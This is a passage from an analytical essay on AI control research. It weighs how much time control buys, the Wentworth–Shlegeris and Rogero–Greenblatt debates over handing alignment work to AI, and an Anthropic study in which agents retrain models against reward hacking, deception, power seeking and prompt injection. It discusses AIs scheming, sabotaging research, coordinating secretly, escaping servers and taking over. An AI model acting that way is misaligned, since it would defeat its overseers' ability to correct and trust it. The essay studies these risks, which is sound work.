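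### Whether the acceleration will feed itself

A doubled pace that stays doubled would halve the time bought, but a pace that keeps rising would do much more damage. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when AI progress would keep accelerating even if nobody added researchers or computing power. In their model, better AI does more research, the research produces more efficient algorithms, and those algorithms produce better AI. The acceleration sustains itself if the product of three elasticities is greater than one:

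return to research × research gained from better AI × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

They set the first term at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5, which means that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to the ECI. The second term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra ECI point must raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

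Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain compounded over 16 points is about 9% a point, but Cunningham and colleagues think the staff were very probably exaggerating.

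This is reassuring about the past two years, but less so about the present, because 9% is an average and the gain per point has probably been rising. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used Anthropic's best internal model in October estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the figure for an earlier model a few months before. If research productivity really doubled while the index rose by less than five points, the gain would be more than 15% a point.

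However, these survey answers came from informal polls on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and METR considered them very weak evidence, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. People gave them with little thought. One person working faster also doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount, since engineers who write code much faster may still have to wait for experiments to run.

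Cunningham and colleagues list several such bottlenecks. Research might run short of computing power or good data, or depend on human judgement that AI can't yet replace. AI might also improve only some of the algorithms involved, which would produce a "growth spurt" that fades once the others hold progress back. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic within 12 months, but it was not confident, and its view changed several times during the investigation.

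The two findings are compatible. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would accelerate with a fixed number of researchers and chips, while METR measured progress at a company that keeps adding both. Progress can therefore run at twice its old speed without being able to keep accelerating on its own. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration did compound, a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. Even a large improvement in defences might then add only weeks. The evidence doesn't establish that this will happen, but it is strong enough that a company shouldn't plan on the 13 months implied by METR's slowest trend.

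The acceleration might also be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues think that near-term acceleration is more likely in tasks a computer can easily check, such as software and mathematics, than in AI's abilities in general. A company can check automatically whether a model has broken into a test network, so hacking would probably improve early. Much alignment research is harder to check. AI could therefore become able to break out of a server sooner without alignment research speeding up as much.

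## Does control only postpone the problem?

Critics of control can accept that it delays catastrophe by months or a few years and still object that it doesn't prevent it. Their argument assumes that AI capability keeps rising and that control has a ceiling, a level of intelligence at which an AI could defeat any practical defence. Suppose the best AI is at 90 on the scale used earlier and gains 2 points a month, the present threshold is 100, and the ceiling is 150. With today's defences, a catastrophe becomes possible in 5 months. The best practical defences would delay that until month 30, and further work on them would not extend the delay.

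Even if Shear is right that control eventually fails, it still has a point if anything people do between month 5 and month 30 affects what happens afterwards.

### When a delay changes the outcome

A delay in crossing the threshold averts a catastrophe if alignment researchers finish their work between the original date and the new one. The delay is unnecessary if they would have finished before the original date, and too short if they finish after the new one. The same reasoning applies to governments negotiating an agreement to stop.

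If F(t) is the probability that researchers finish alignment by time t, the chance that the delay makes the difference is:

F(new crossing date) − F(old crossing date)

For illustration, suppose researchers are equally likely to finish at any time over the next ten years, and AI would cross the threshold three years from now. They have a 30% chance of finishing in time. Eight extra months, which is what a fourfold increase in task length buys if time horizons double every four months, raise that to about 37%. The delay therefore adds about 7 percentage points. Other assumptions give very different answers:

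| When researchers would finish | Chance of finishing within 3 years | Chance with 8 more months | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any time in the next 10 years | 30% | 36.7% | 6.7 |
| The same, but with a 50% chance that they never finish | 15% | 18.3% | 3.3 |
| The same, but with a 95% chance that they never finish | 1.5% | 1.8% | 0.3 |
| Any time between years 2 and 5 | 33.3% | 55.6% | 22.2 |
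| Any time between years 10 and 20 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The value of a delay depends heavily on how hard alignment is. *How Hard a Problem Is Alignment?* argues that if alignment is about as big a project as the Apollo programme, which cost roughly $200 billion in today's money, society can afford it and should fund it far more generously. If alignment is impossible, the essay argues, the only rational course is to enforce a pause before anyone builds the dangerous systems. In that case, control could still give people more time to arrange the pause, but waiting for alignment would achieve nothing.

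The calculation is too strict in treating the threshold as fatal. An AI above it could cause a catastrophe, but it might not be scheming, or it might wait for a better opportunity. Suppose each month above the threshold carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, and researchers finish the alignment work 12 months after AI would have crossed the threshold without a delay. With no delay, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe in that time is 54%. An eight-month delay leaves only four months of risk and raises the chance to 81%. Real monthly risks wouldn't be independent, since an AI that isn't scheming one month probably isn't scheming the next. Still, a delay can help even if the alignment work finishes somewhat late.

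Extra time can also advance alignment research that extra money does little to speed up. Some of the work probably has to happen in order, because each result suggests the next question, so a company that quadrupled its team would probably not finish in a quarter of the time.

### Wentworth's two-phase model

In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that control deals with a small part of the risk. He starts from a simplified model with two phases. In the first, AI is roughly as capable as people and can do useful research. In the second, it is superintelligent. He describes control research as concerned only with scheming in the first phase.

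Wentworth thinks most of the danger lies in the second phase, because superintelligence would very probably kill people or permanently disempower them unless someone had already solved technical problems that nobody now knows how to solve. Early AI has to help solve those problems. He expects it to fail mainly by producing research that looks sound but is wrong, which can happen without scheming.

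He has heard many researchers put P(doom) between 2% and 20% because that is how likely they think early AI is to scheme successfully. He thinks that range is sensible for early scheming but leaves out most of the risk.

A commenter on the essay gave the model numbers, with a 10% risk in the first phase and a 99% risk in the second. People have to survive both:

P(survival) = (1 − early risk) × (1 − later risk)

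With these numbers, the chance of survival is 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9%. If control removed the early risk entirely, that would rise only to 1%. The result depends heavily on the 99% figure, which came from the commenter because Wentworth gave no exact probability.

| Later risk | Survival with a 10% early risk | Survival with no early risk |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.9% | 1% |
| 50% | 45% | 50% |
| 25% | 67.5% | 75% |

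The 25% comes from Ryan Greenblatt, in a discussion of another of Wentworth's essays, *So You Want to Make Marginal Progress*. Greenblatt thought that careful and laborious use of methods like today's could reduce the risk of handing control to superintelligence to perhaps 25%, and he could imagine someone persuading him of a considerably lower figure. He wasn't forecasting what companies will do. Wentworth found it hard to imagine that anything like this was plausible.

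Removing a 10% early risk increases the overall chance of survival by a ninth, whatever the later risk. In absolute terms, this gain is larger when people are more likely to survive the second phase. Optimists about superintelligence therefore have more reason to value control than pessimists do, although one might expect confidence about alignment to make control seem less necessary.

Wentworth also considers a model with more than two phases, in which each generation of AI helps build the next. He thinks this makes the problem harder, because every generation has to get its successor to carry on solving the alignment problem, all the way up to superintelligence. If ten generations each had a 90% chance of getting this right, all ten would succeed about 35% of the time. Making the first generation certain to succeed would raise that only to 39%.

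### How much effort control deserves

The commenter who supplied the numbers reached the opposite conclusion to Wentworth. They supposed that spending a billion dollars on control research would cut the early risk from 10% to 5%, and spending a billion dollars on alignment research would cut the later risk from 99% to 98%. They thought both were excellent uses of money.

These figures look arbitrary, but they follow from an assumption that a billion dollars buys the same improvement in the log-odds of survival in either field. The odds of survival are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, and adding one unit to their natural logarithm multiplies them by about 2.72. The commenter's rounded figures correspond to roughly doubling the odds. One full unit in natural logarithms has these effects:

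| Where the unit goes | Odds of surviving that phase | Risk in that phase | Overall survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | from 9:1 to 24.5:1 | from 10% to 3.9% | from 0.9% to 0.96% |
| Alignment | from 1:99 to 1:36.4 | from 99% to 97.3% | from 0.9% to 2.4% |

The same improvement in log-odds adds 1.5 percentage points to overall survival when applied to alignment and 0.06 when applied to control, so the gain from alignment is about 25 times as large. With the commenter's smaller improvements, overall survival reaches 1.8% through alignment and 0.95% through control, and the gain from alignment is still 18 times as large.

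The commenter is right that control would be worth the money on these assumptions. Raising the chance of survival by 0.05 percentage points for eight billion people would save an expected four million lives, at $250 each. But this doesn't answer Wentworth, who was arguing about which research to prioritise. If money or good researchers are scarce, the model implies that they should go to alignment first.

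That could change if control is much easier to improve. The value of a small reduction in the log-odds of catastrophe is proportional to the risk in that phase. If the risk is 10% from early AI and 99% from superintelligence, control is the better investment only if the same money reduces the log-odds about ten times as much as it would in alignment. It might, since Redwood thinks companies can control early AI systems without any fundamental breakthrough, while Wentworth says humanity has no idea how to align superintelligence. But nobody has measured how much a billion dollars would reduce the risk in either field.

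In a comment on the essay, Buck Shlegeris called it a reasonable account of control's main limitations, but he was unconvinced that they should reduce control's share of safety research below about 20%. His main reason was that early AIs could do enormous damage by escaping or sabotaging research, and that preventing this seems good under a wide range of assumptions.

A small extension of the model shows what a 20% share might imply. Suppose each doubling of spending in a field adds the same amount of log-odds, so that returns diminish as the field grows. The best split is then in proportion to the risks that remain:

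control's share = early risk / (early risk + later risk)

With an early risk of 10%, control should get 9% of the effort if the later risk is 99%, 17% if it is 50%, and 29% if it is 25%. Even someone as pessimistic as the commenter would therefore give control more than a token share. A 20% share corresponds to a later risk of 40%, though Shlegeris didn't derive his figure this way. The formula suggests that people who agree about early AI can still disagree about how much effort control should get, because they disagree about superintelligence.

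### Whether early control lowers the later risk

The two-phase model treats the later risk as fixed, whatever happens in the first phase. This leaves out the main reason for buying time, which is that control now might make superintelligence safer later. Even a slight effect would matter, because reducing the later risk from 99% to 98.9% would help survival about as much as removing all of the early risk.

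To include the extra eight months in the model, suppose the chance of surviving superintelligence is the chance that researchers finish alignment within three years, and that they are equally likely to finish at any point in that period or in the eight months after it. The delay then multiplies their chance of finishing in time by 3.67/3, or about 1.22. If the later risk was 50%, it falls to 39%, and overall survival rises from 45% to 55%, which is twice the gain from removing the early risk. If the later risk was 99%, the delay still adds twice as much as removing the early risk, but survival rises only from 0.9% to 1.1%.

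So the missing link makes control more valuable, but control still helps little if we are extremely pessimistic about alignment. If researchers have almost no chance of solving alignment in three years, another eight months probably adds little to that chance, unless they are close to an answer that they would just miss without the delay.

Control could also lower the later risk by protecting research from sabotage. Another commenter on Wentworth's essay gave the example of an AI that deliberately spoils an experiment meant to show what is happening inside a model. People might then rely on the false result when they build its successor. The commenter conceded that control postpones the problem, but thought it could help ensure that AIs contribute to solving it. Shlegeris counts getting useful research out of a scheming AI as part of control, although he said most work until then had aimed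 at preventing sudden catastrophes.

An escaped AI could make the second phase more dangerous too. Shlegeris raised the possibility that developers would feel forced to build an uncontrollable superintelligence to deal with it, when they would otherwise have waited. In that case, the escape could make a later catastrophe much more likely even if it didn't cause one directly.

Wentworth agreed that scheming would make it harder to get sound research from early AI, but he thought early AIs were unlikely to scheme enough, or competently enough, for scheming to be the main obstacle. One critic replied that this seemed to mean it wouldn't matter if huge numbers of AIs as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann were plotting against people, which the critic called crazy. Wentworth answered that the decisive AIs might arrive before there were huge numbers of such systems, that simple checks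 on an AI's reasoning might still work, or that the AIs might not scheme or might fail to cooperate with one another. He added that the future might be too strange for the comparison to be useful.

About eight months after the original exchange, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had identified their disagreement but hadn't debated it. Wentworth expects scheming in early AI to be unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. Wentworth thought Shlegeris hadn't really argued against the core of the critique, and that he himself hadn't argued strongly against Shlegeris's main reason for valuing control. Shlegeris had already acknowledged that he had never justified a detailed estimate of control's importance, partly because that requires forecasting the development of powerful AI.

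The value of a delay also depends on what researchers have to finish. In the same discussion, one defender of control proposed aiming for trustworthy AIs that could replace every human working on safety but aren't yet superintelligent. These AIs would then take over the work on superintelligence. Building them is probably easier than aligning superintelligence directly, so researchers would be more likely to succeed within a few extra months.

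Wentworth thinks that safely handing the work over to AI is not much easier than solving the superintelligence problem itself. In the discussion of *So You Want to Make Marginal Progress*, he argued that people would have to recognise research that only looks good and make sure that the AI's more powerful successors stay aligned, which he considers the core of that problem. Greenblatt asked whether handing the work to aliens, or to another group of people, would be fatal for the same reason. Wentworth said that it would be with aliens, and that with humans it would depend on the details.

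People routinely hand unsolved problems to successors they trust, which is a good reason to think the easier goal isn't entirely an illusion. Researchers would still need to make AIs trustworthy in the way a good human colleague is, and be able to tell when they have succeeded.

### Whether small contributions add up

The g(doom) commenter relied on thousands of people each contributing a little. This works well when the contributions are independent. If a thousand people each removed one two-thousandth of the remaining risk, together they would remove about 39% of the original risk.

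Research contributions often depend on one another. Wentworth's essay on marginal progress compares research to friends planning a drive to Los Angeles. Alice works out the main route while the others settle smaller matters, such as where to buy petrol. If the others plan around one road and Alice chooses another, most of their work is wasted. Wentworth thinks almost every research field has a central problem like Alice's, and that solutions to smaller problems usually help only if they would fit many possible solutions to the central one. A reader of Redwood's article similarly complained that when a field is thoroughly confused, thousands of contributors mostly add to the confusion.

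Greenblatt replied that many fields advance through small improvements that fit together easily. His examples were medicine, mechanical engineering, computer chess and current work on making AI more capable. Wentworth answered that those fields had already solved their central problems. A mechanical engineer in the discussion partly supported each of them. The engineer said that the bottleneck in designing a surgical robot is usually working out the requirements, and that if those are wrong, even the best design will be wrong. But to the engineer, robotics as a whole seemed to advance more through many small improvements, with the main bottleneck changing every few years.

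Control itself is closer to Greenblatt's picture. One engineer can fix a server flaw while another improves monitoring, and neither needs a general theory of intelligence first. The easiest remaining route to catastrophe still limits what they achieve together, but they know enough about how companies use AI to work on several routes at once.

Alignment may be closer to Wentworth's picture. That would be a problem for a strategy of buying time, because many small contributions to control might be buying time for a breakthrough that small contributions can't produce. Extra time would still help, since a breakthrough is more likely in four years than in three. But people would have to spend some of that time on the central problem, and steady progress on easier problems could make them think they were closer to a breakthrough than they were.

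### What a sudden jump in capability would do

All these calculations depend on AI passing through the range between the old threshold and the new one, but a large enough jump in capability would skip that range. Suppose better defences raise the threshold from 100 to 108, and the next model is equally likely to land anywhere between 100 and 300. There is only a 4% chance that it lands below 108, where the better defences would stop it.

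Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has described a well-known version of this worry, the "sharp left turn". He expects an AI's capabilities to become general quite abruptly while its alignment fails to generalise with them, so many of the properties that had made it safe would break. His argument is mainly about alignment, but it also applies to control, because defences tested on weaker systems might be useless against the more capable one.

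Old methods can fail even if AI doesn't become superintelligent overnight. Wentworth imagines companies reaching human-level AI by greatly increasing how much a model reasons before it answers. Today a person can read at least some of that reasoning. With enough of it, he thinks, the record would resemble that of a whole simulated society, too long to review and too dependent on context for spot checks to help much. A company that relied on reading its AI's reasoning would lose that defence even if each part of the reasoning was no cleverer than before.

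Defenders of control don't think it requires smooth progress. One of them, replying to the reader who objected to Redwood's article, said that the most obvious measures would probably work on models of several sizes. This is plausible for some defences, since a flaw that engineers have fixed stays fixed when a more capable model arrives, although the new model may find others. The claim is less plausible for defences that depend on people understanding what the AI is doing.

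The effect of a jump also depends on its cause. An AI that improves itself needs computing power and permission to train a successor, and control can deny it both. One purpose of control is to prevent an AI from secretly running its own research on the company's computers. But controls on the old model don't prevent the company itself from training a far more capable one.

The time gained from control also depends on when capabilities jump. Suppose an AI's capability is at 98 and rises by 2 points a month until a huge jump a year from now. A catastrophe becomes possible in one month if the threshold is 100, and in five months if better defences have raised it to 108. The defences add four months of safety even though the later jump would overwhelm them. They add no time only if the jump comes while the AI is still below the old threshold and takes it past the new one.

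Reasoning models are some precedent for a sudden jump in capability, but that jump was far smaller than a leap from harmless AI to superintelligence. People who think such a leap is possible should give less weight to the time that control adds, but not dismiss it. Someone who saw a 40% chance that a jump would make the work useless would count eight extra months as about five.

Preparation is also worth less when researchers don't know what kind of AI they are preparing for. In the discussion of Alice's route, a commenter suggested that if one road is 65% likely, it can make sense to plan for that road and accept that the work may be wasted. Wentworth agreed, provided people know enough to narrow the choice that far. He thinks the harder case is when they don't even know what the options are. The case for control is stronger while the most capable AIs resemble the ones researchers can already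 test, and it weakens with each major change in how companies build them.

Companies can train new models in smaller steps and test their defences at each one, which makes it less likely that a model will be far more capable than any they have prepared for. Smaller steps require more time and money, so a company that fears falling behind may not take them.

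## Can an AI be capable enough to help with alignment but too weak to take over?

The time gained through control is much more useful if AI systems can do alignment research during it. They would have to be good enough at research to help while remaining below the catastrophe threshold. Researchers call this range of capability a sweet spot and disagree about whether it exists.

### When a sweet spot exists

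Let U be the level of capability at which AI becomes useful for alignment research, and T the catastrophe threshold. A sweet spot exists only if T is higher than U:

width of the sweet spot = T − U

Control can create or widen a sweet spot by raising T. Suppose that, on the scale used earlier, AI becomes useful at 104 but could cause a catastrophe at 100 with today's defences. There is no sweet spot, because any AI good enough to help is already dangerous. If better defences raise T to 112, AIs between 104 and 112 can help without being able to cause a catastrophe. If AI gains 2 points a month, it passes through that range in four months, but a company willing to stop there could keep using AIs in that range for longer.

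Now suppose that AI becomes useful for alignment only at 160, while control still works only up to 150. Control can then delay a catastrophe, but no amount of it will give us an AI that is both capable enough to help and unable to take over.

Stricter control can also raise U. An AI that has to wait for a person to approve every experiment gets less done, so it may need to be more intelligent to be worth using. If the defences that raise T to 112 also raise U from 104 to 109, the sweet spot is only 3 points wide and lasts six weeks.

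U also depends on which research tasks the AI is meant to help with. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, from fuzzy ones, such as judging what a result implies. Experts can agree on whether a crisp task has been done correctly, but may reasonably disagree about a fuzzy one. An AI could therefore help substantially with crisp tasks well before it could do all of safety research. People who argue about the sweet spot often have different levels of U in mind.

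AI may also become good at speeding up AI development before it is much use for alignment. One critic expects this because it is easier to tell whether a model performs better than whether it will keep the same aims as it gets smarter. If so, AI would already be improving faster by the time it could help with alignment, which would shorten the period when it is capable enough to help but too weak to take over.

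### Rogero's case against it

More capable AIs would have a better chance of solving alignment, but creating them is riskier, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out. In *We won't get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel*, Joe Rogero (2025) argues that there is probably no capability level at which AIs could solve alignment without being dangerous.

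Rogero starts from a thought experiment by Ryan Greenblatt about AIs that outperform the top human experts in AI research, safety research, philosophy and most other digital fields. He thinks there is about a 60% chance that such abilities, combined with the speed and number of today's AIs, would be enough to take over the world. He allows that a weaker AI might make progress on alignment, but he is more than 90% confident that an AI smart enough to solve alignment would also be smart enough to question why it should solve it.

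He also thinks such an AI would very likely notice if its own goals differed from its developers'. Human instructions contain conflicts and ambiguities, and an AI that asked a person about every one would never finish anything. It would have to work out which conflicts matter and how to settle them, and an AI that can do this with people's aims can probably do it with its own. Its job would also require it to spend the equivalent of years thinking about what drives AIs.

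Rogero quotes a colleague who sets an even stricter condition for a sweet spot. The AI would have to be able to solve alignment but unable to defeat humanity or design a successor that could. This is hard to satisfy because many of the skills needed to make AI safer also help make it more powerful.

Even if a sweet spot exists, Rogero expects the leading companies to go straight past it. A company could easily miss a narrow one without being reckless. If new models arrive 8 points apart, as in the earlier example, a sweet spot 2 points wide will probably fall between two of them. If control widens it to 8 points, one model will land in it, but the company still has to use that model for alignment research.

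The argument about motives does little to weaken the case for control, because control already assumes that an AI knows what it wants and is trying to get it. In the discussion of Rogero's post, Buck Shlegeris replied that when he imagines misaligned AIs doing useful research, he doesn't normally imagine that they are unaware of being misaligned. He thinks people can get useful work out of them anyway.

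Rogero answered that he suspected any AI smart enough to solve alignment is also smart enough to escape control, but he wanted to study control further before arguing this in detail. In a sequel three days later, he gave about a 70% chance that any amount of thinking power that is enough to solve alignment would also be enough to defeat humanity. He thought it made little difference whether a company spread the work across more copies of an AI or more years.

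If that is right, running many weaker AIs for a long time won't give a company a system that can help with alignment but can't take over. But people can openly collect the research results of a thousand AIs working separately, whereas a thousand AIs that want to rebel together have to coordinate in secret. As long as control prevents that coordination, the group can be more useful than any single member without becoming more dangerous to the same degree.

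### Greenblatt's two stages

Greenblatt agreed with much of the post. He accepted that AIs like those in his thought experiment would pose a serious threat and would be at least challenging to control while they did productive work. He also thought they could probably take over without becoming more capable if people deployed them widely for several years and assumed they were aligned. He did not claim that an AI too weak to rebel could fully automate safety research.

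In his plan, people first use controlled AIs for a lot of helpful work short of full automation. This work helps them align AIs that are just capable enough to take over safety research. People then hand the research over to those AIs, which align their successors.

Suppose AI can help substantially with safety research at a capability level of 90, control works up to 112, and AI can automate all safety research at 115. A company whose AI gains 2 points a month would have 11 months of help from controlled AIs. It would use them to prepare for the AI at 115, which would have to be aligned because the company could not control it. Rogero is right that in this example no AI is both capable enough to fully automate safety research and weak enough to control, but controlled AIs can still do part of the research over a wide range of capability.

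The controlled stage matters because the company doesn't have to know whether the early AIs are scheming. Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which each AI helps to align a slightly more capable successor and to estimate how likely that successor is to scheme. The plan needs a first AI that isn't scheming, and the hope is that each gap in capability is small enough for the current AI to do the research its successor requires. Greenblatt's second stage also needs a trustworthy first AI, but people would have controlled AIs to help them produce it.

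Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* develops the second stage and recommends handing over to AIs only slightly above the minimum capability needed, because less capable AIs are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee. Waiting for a smarter AI just to get the work done faster would gain little, because if people need several months to prepare a safe handoff, it hardly matters whether the AI then works 20 or 500 times as fast as they do.

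Even AIs near the minimum could do a great deal of research. In the comment that Rogero criticised, Greenblatt guessed that a company might have 3 million years of AI labour each year, from AIs running 50 times as fast as people. That implies 60,000 AIs running at once. If a fifth of them worked on alignment for two months, they would do about as much work as 12,000 expert researchers would in eight years. Greenblatt rounded the number of researchers to 10,000 and stressed that his estimate was very uncertain.

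Companies could also lower the handoff level by improving an AI's safety research skills faster than the skills that make it dangerous. Redwood Research suggests working on judgement and on reasoning about confusing conceptual problems, which companies might otherwise neglect. *Bounded AI might be viable* proposes AIs that are capable in the areas where people want help and incapable in dangerous ones.

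This could make the sweet spot wider than it would be if intelligence were a single scale, but some skills are hard to separate. An AI that learns to write software for experiments also learns much of what it would need for hacking. A deeper difficulty, according to Redwood Research, is that safety research might require an AI to learn from as few examples as a top human expert does. Since an AI can train on far more data than anyone sees in a lifetime, one that learned so efficiently might quickly become superhuman at almost everything. Redwood Research guesses that the handoff doesn't require this ability, but isn't confident.

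### Why the handoff can't rest on control

Limits on an AI's permissions are part of the defences around it, so giving it more authority lowers the level of capability it needs to cause a catastrophe. At the handoff, people let AIs decide how to train their successors, how to judge whether those successors are safe, and when to build more powerful ones. An AI that couldn't have escaped from a guarded server might easily misuse that authority. Greenblatt grants that AIs trusted with all of this could take over "almost by definition".

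Control also depends on people checking the AIs' work, and they can't reliably check something like an overall strategy for dealing with AI risk. Redwood Research therefore concludes that a handoff that relies mostly on control wouldn't work. People could move towards a handoff gradually, trusting AIs with some tasks while controlling them on others. Aligned AIs of about human ability might also control a more capable AI, but people would have to align those supervisors first.

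This makes the first trusted AI the hardest part of the plan. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) calls fully automated alignment research a contradiction in terms, because people must still do the last piece of alignment work, which is building the final automated researcher. He doubts they can do it well with so little idea of what the process might lead to. The objection also applies to Greenblatt's plan, but his plan gives people more help with that last piece.

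Rogero's point about motives is also much stronger here than in the controlled stage. Greenblatt agrees that AIs this capable will often come to understand their own drives. He thinks they would need "mundane reflective stability", meaning they don't decide to conspire against people once they understand their motives and options better. He thinks this is probably hard to achieve, but that AIs at this level are reasonably likely not to scheme even without a special effort to prevent it. In the earlier exchange with his thought experiment, he put the chance of scheming by default at roughly 40%.

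Once control no longer holds, scheming would almost certainly lead to catastrophe, so a 40% chance of scheming means a risk of almost 40%. If work by controlled AIs reduced the chance of scheming to 20%, it would halve the risk at the handoff. The main question still open between Greenblatt and Rogero is whether such work could achieve this.

### Whether partial progress on alignment helps

Part of their disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Rogero calls an AI aligned if it would steer towards what people would want on full reflection, even if it became superintelligent. Greenblatt needs AIs that robustly pursue the intended aims while doing safety research and managing the situation, which he considers a much weaker requirement. An AI could meet this requirement and still be unfit to run the world forever.

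But they also disagree about what partial alignment achieves. Rogero thinks it makes higher capabilities safer by "basically zero" until people have very nearly solved the problem. In his view, any AI whose goals differ even slightly from people's has a reason to seize power, and a smart enough AI will see it. He also points out that nobody knows how to give even a weak AI specific goals, and thinks learning to do so properly would solve most of the problem for superintelligence too.

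Even if Rogero is right that a nearly aligned AI is as dangerous as a badly misaligned one, partial progress in research could still help. Better methods could raise the chance that the first trusted AI is aligned enough, just as another month of study makes a student more likely to pass an exam that gives no credit for a near miss.

But extra study does little for a student who has barely started the course, and Rogero's view of alignment is closer to this. In his sequel, he guessed that when AIs reach the level needed for a handoff, people will have done about 0.1% of the work required to align superintelligence. Greenblatt would reply that people need to finish only the part that makes the first trusted AIs safe. He is fairly confident that sufficiently good AIs would then improve their own alignment and judgement from one generation to the next, though he admits it is unclear how easily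 people could start this process.

Whether such an AI could help also depends on the kind of research alignment requires. In the same discussion, Simon Lermen compared alignment to an excavation where nobody knows what is underground. If it is all sand, enough workers with shovels will get through it. He thinks they will more likely hit bedrock, meaning problems that need a genius-level breakthrough, and that human-level AI labour won't help with those. In that case, the sweet spot would be smaller or might not exist.

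If alignment requires a breakthrough, U is higher, but it may still be below the threshold, because people without superhuman intelligence have made many scientific breakthroughs. Controlled AIs could also help indirectly by doing routine work, which would give human researchers more time for the hard problem. This would help much less than Greenblatt hopes, since the pace would still depend on how quickly a few people had the right ideas.

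### Why the last stretch may matter most

One defender of control expects each gain in AI capability to help alignment research more than the previous gain of the same size. If so, the last gains below the threshold would help more than equal gains earlier on.

There is a simple reason to expect this. If AI works 20 times as fast as people but can do only a share a of the research, the parts left to people hold everything back:

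overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a / 20)

| Share of the work AI can do | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 times |
| 80% | 4.2 times |
| 90% | 6.9 times |
| 95% | 10.3 times |
| 99% | 16.8 times |

Raising the share of research done by AI from 50% to 80% adds just over 2 to the speed-up factor, while raising it from 80% to 99% adds more than 12. However, checking the AI's work is part of the research. If people must do 10% of the work themselves to maintain control, the overall speed-up can't exceed a factor of 10, however fast the AI becomes.

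Suppose that an AI with a capability of 90 does one unit of useful research a month, and that its monthly output doubles with every 4 points of capability. If it gains 2 points a month, it does about 13 units before it reaches a threshold of 100. Better defences that raise the threshold to 108 add only four months to the original five, but the AI does another 49 units in that time, which more than quadruples the total.

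The danger also grows over this range. More capable AIs are more likely to become misaligned enough to deceive their developers and work against them, according to Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*. Nobody knows exactly where the threshold is, but if it is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 116, a company that goes up to 108 has a 50% chance of passing it. Stopping at 104 would cut that chance to 25%, but the AI would have done only 30 of the 62 units by then.

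The company can make up the difference by waiting. At 104 the AI does about 11 units a month, so it would reach 62 units after a pause of about three months, compared with two months if the company pushed on to 108. The extra month is worth it to halve the chance of crossing the threshold. Pushing on makes more sense if the remaining research is too hard for the weaker AI at any speed, or if a less careful competitor is about to overtake the company.

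Redwood Research accepts that it could be worth doing controlled research with AIs well above the minimum level for a handoff, if the extra work justified the extra risk. But it worries that companies will use safety as an excuse to keep building more powerful systems, and by default it favours handing over near the minimum.

To show that the last stretch of capability before takeover becomes possible is unusually valuable, researchers would have to compare successive models on the same alignment problems, with the same computing power and under the control measures a company would really use. They would also need to count the time people spend checking the results and see whether the results hold up later. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers problems with measurable answers, but cautions that its results may not carry over to open-ended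 research.

Intelligence has no agreed unit, so a curve of research output against general capability could look steep on one scale and flat on another. A company would learn more by comparing each model's research output with its dangerous abilities, such as its success at attacking test networks. If useful research doubled from one model to the next while those abilities rose only slightly, the company would have a good case for working closer to the threshold. If the dangerous abilities rose just as fast, the company would do better to stop earlier and give a weaker model more time.

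## Can AI do alignment research that people can trust?

An AI that is capable enough to do alignment research but weak enough to control helps only if people can tell its good research from its bad research. People can already do this for some kinds of alignment work, and on that work Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, found better methods within hours than experienced researchers had proposed. But it did badly when it had to decide for itself what would count as an answer.

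### Repairing known failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study that Anthropic released in August 2026, had AI agents retrain small open-weight models to remove ten kinds of bad behaviour. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a long task on its own, for instance by writing and running code. A later version of the study has a more modest title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.)

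| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | gives up a true answer to agree with the user | 26% |
| Concealing uncertainty | answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Hallucination | makes claims its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Power seeking | acts covertly or harmfully to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Privacy violation | reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
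| Social bias | lets someone's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
| Jailbreaks | complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Prompt injection | obeys instructions hidden in the data it reads | 79% |
| Deception | says what it privately knows to be false, under pressure | 82% |
| Reward hacking | exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of pursuing the goal | 96% |

For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method and write a short paper explaining it before seeing any results. Once an automated monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip, and a separate program scored the outcome. The agents could read one another's results and build on them. They weren't allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model, so any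 improvement had to come from the method.

The scores come from three to five benchmarks, or standard tests, for each failure. On each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the new training had covered:

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which rewards improvement on all of them. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another would score 30%, where an ordinary average would give 50%. If a method made no progress on even one benchmark, its overall score was zero. They also rejected methods that made a model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

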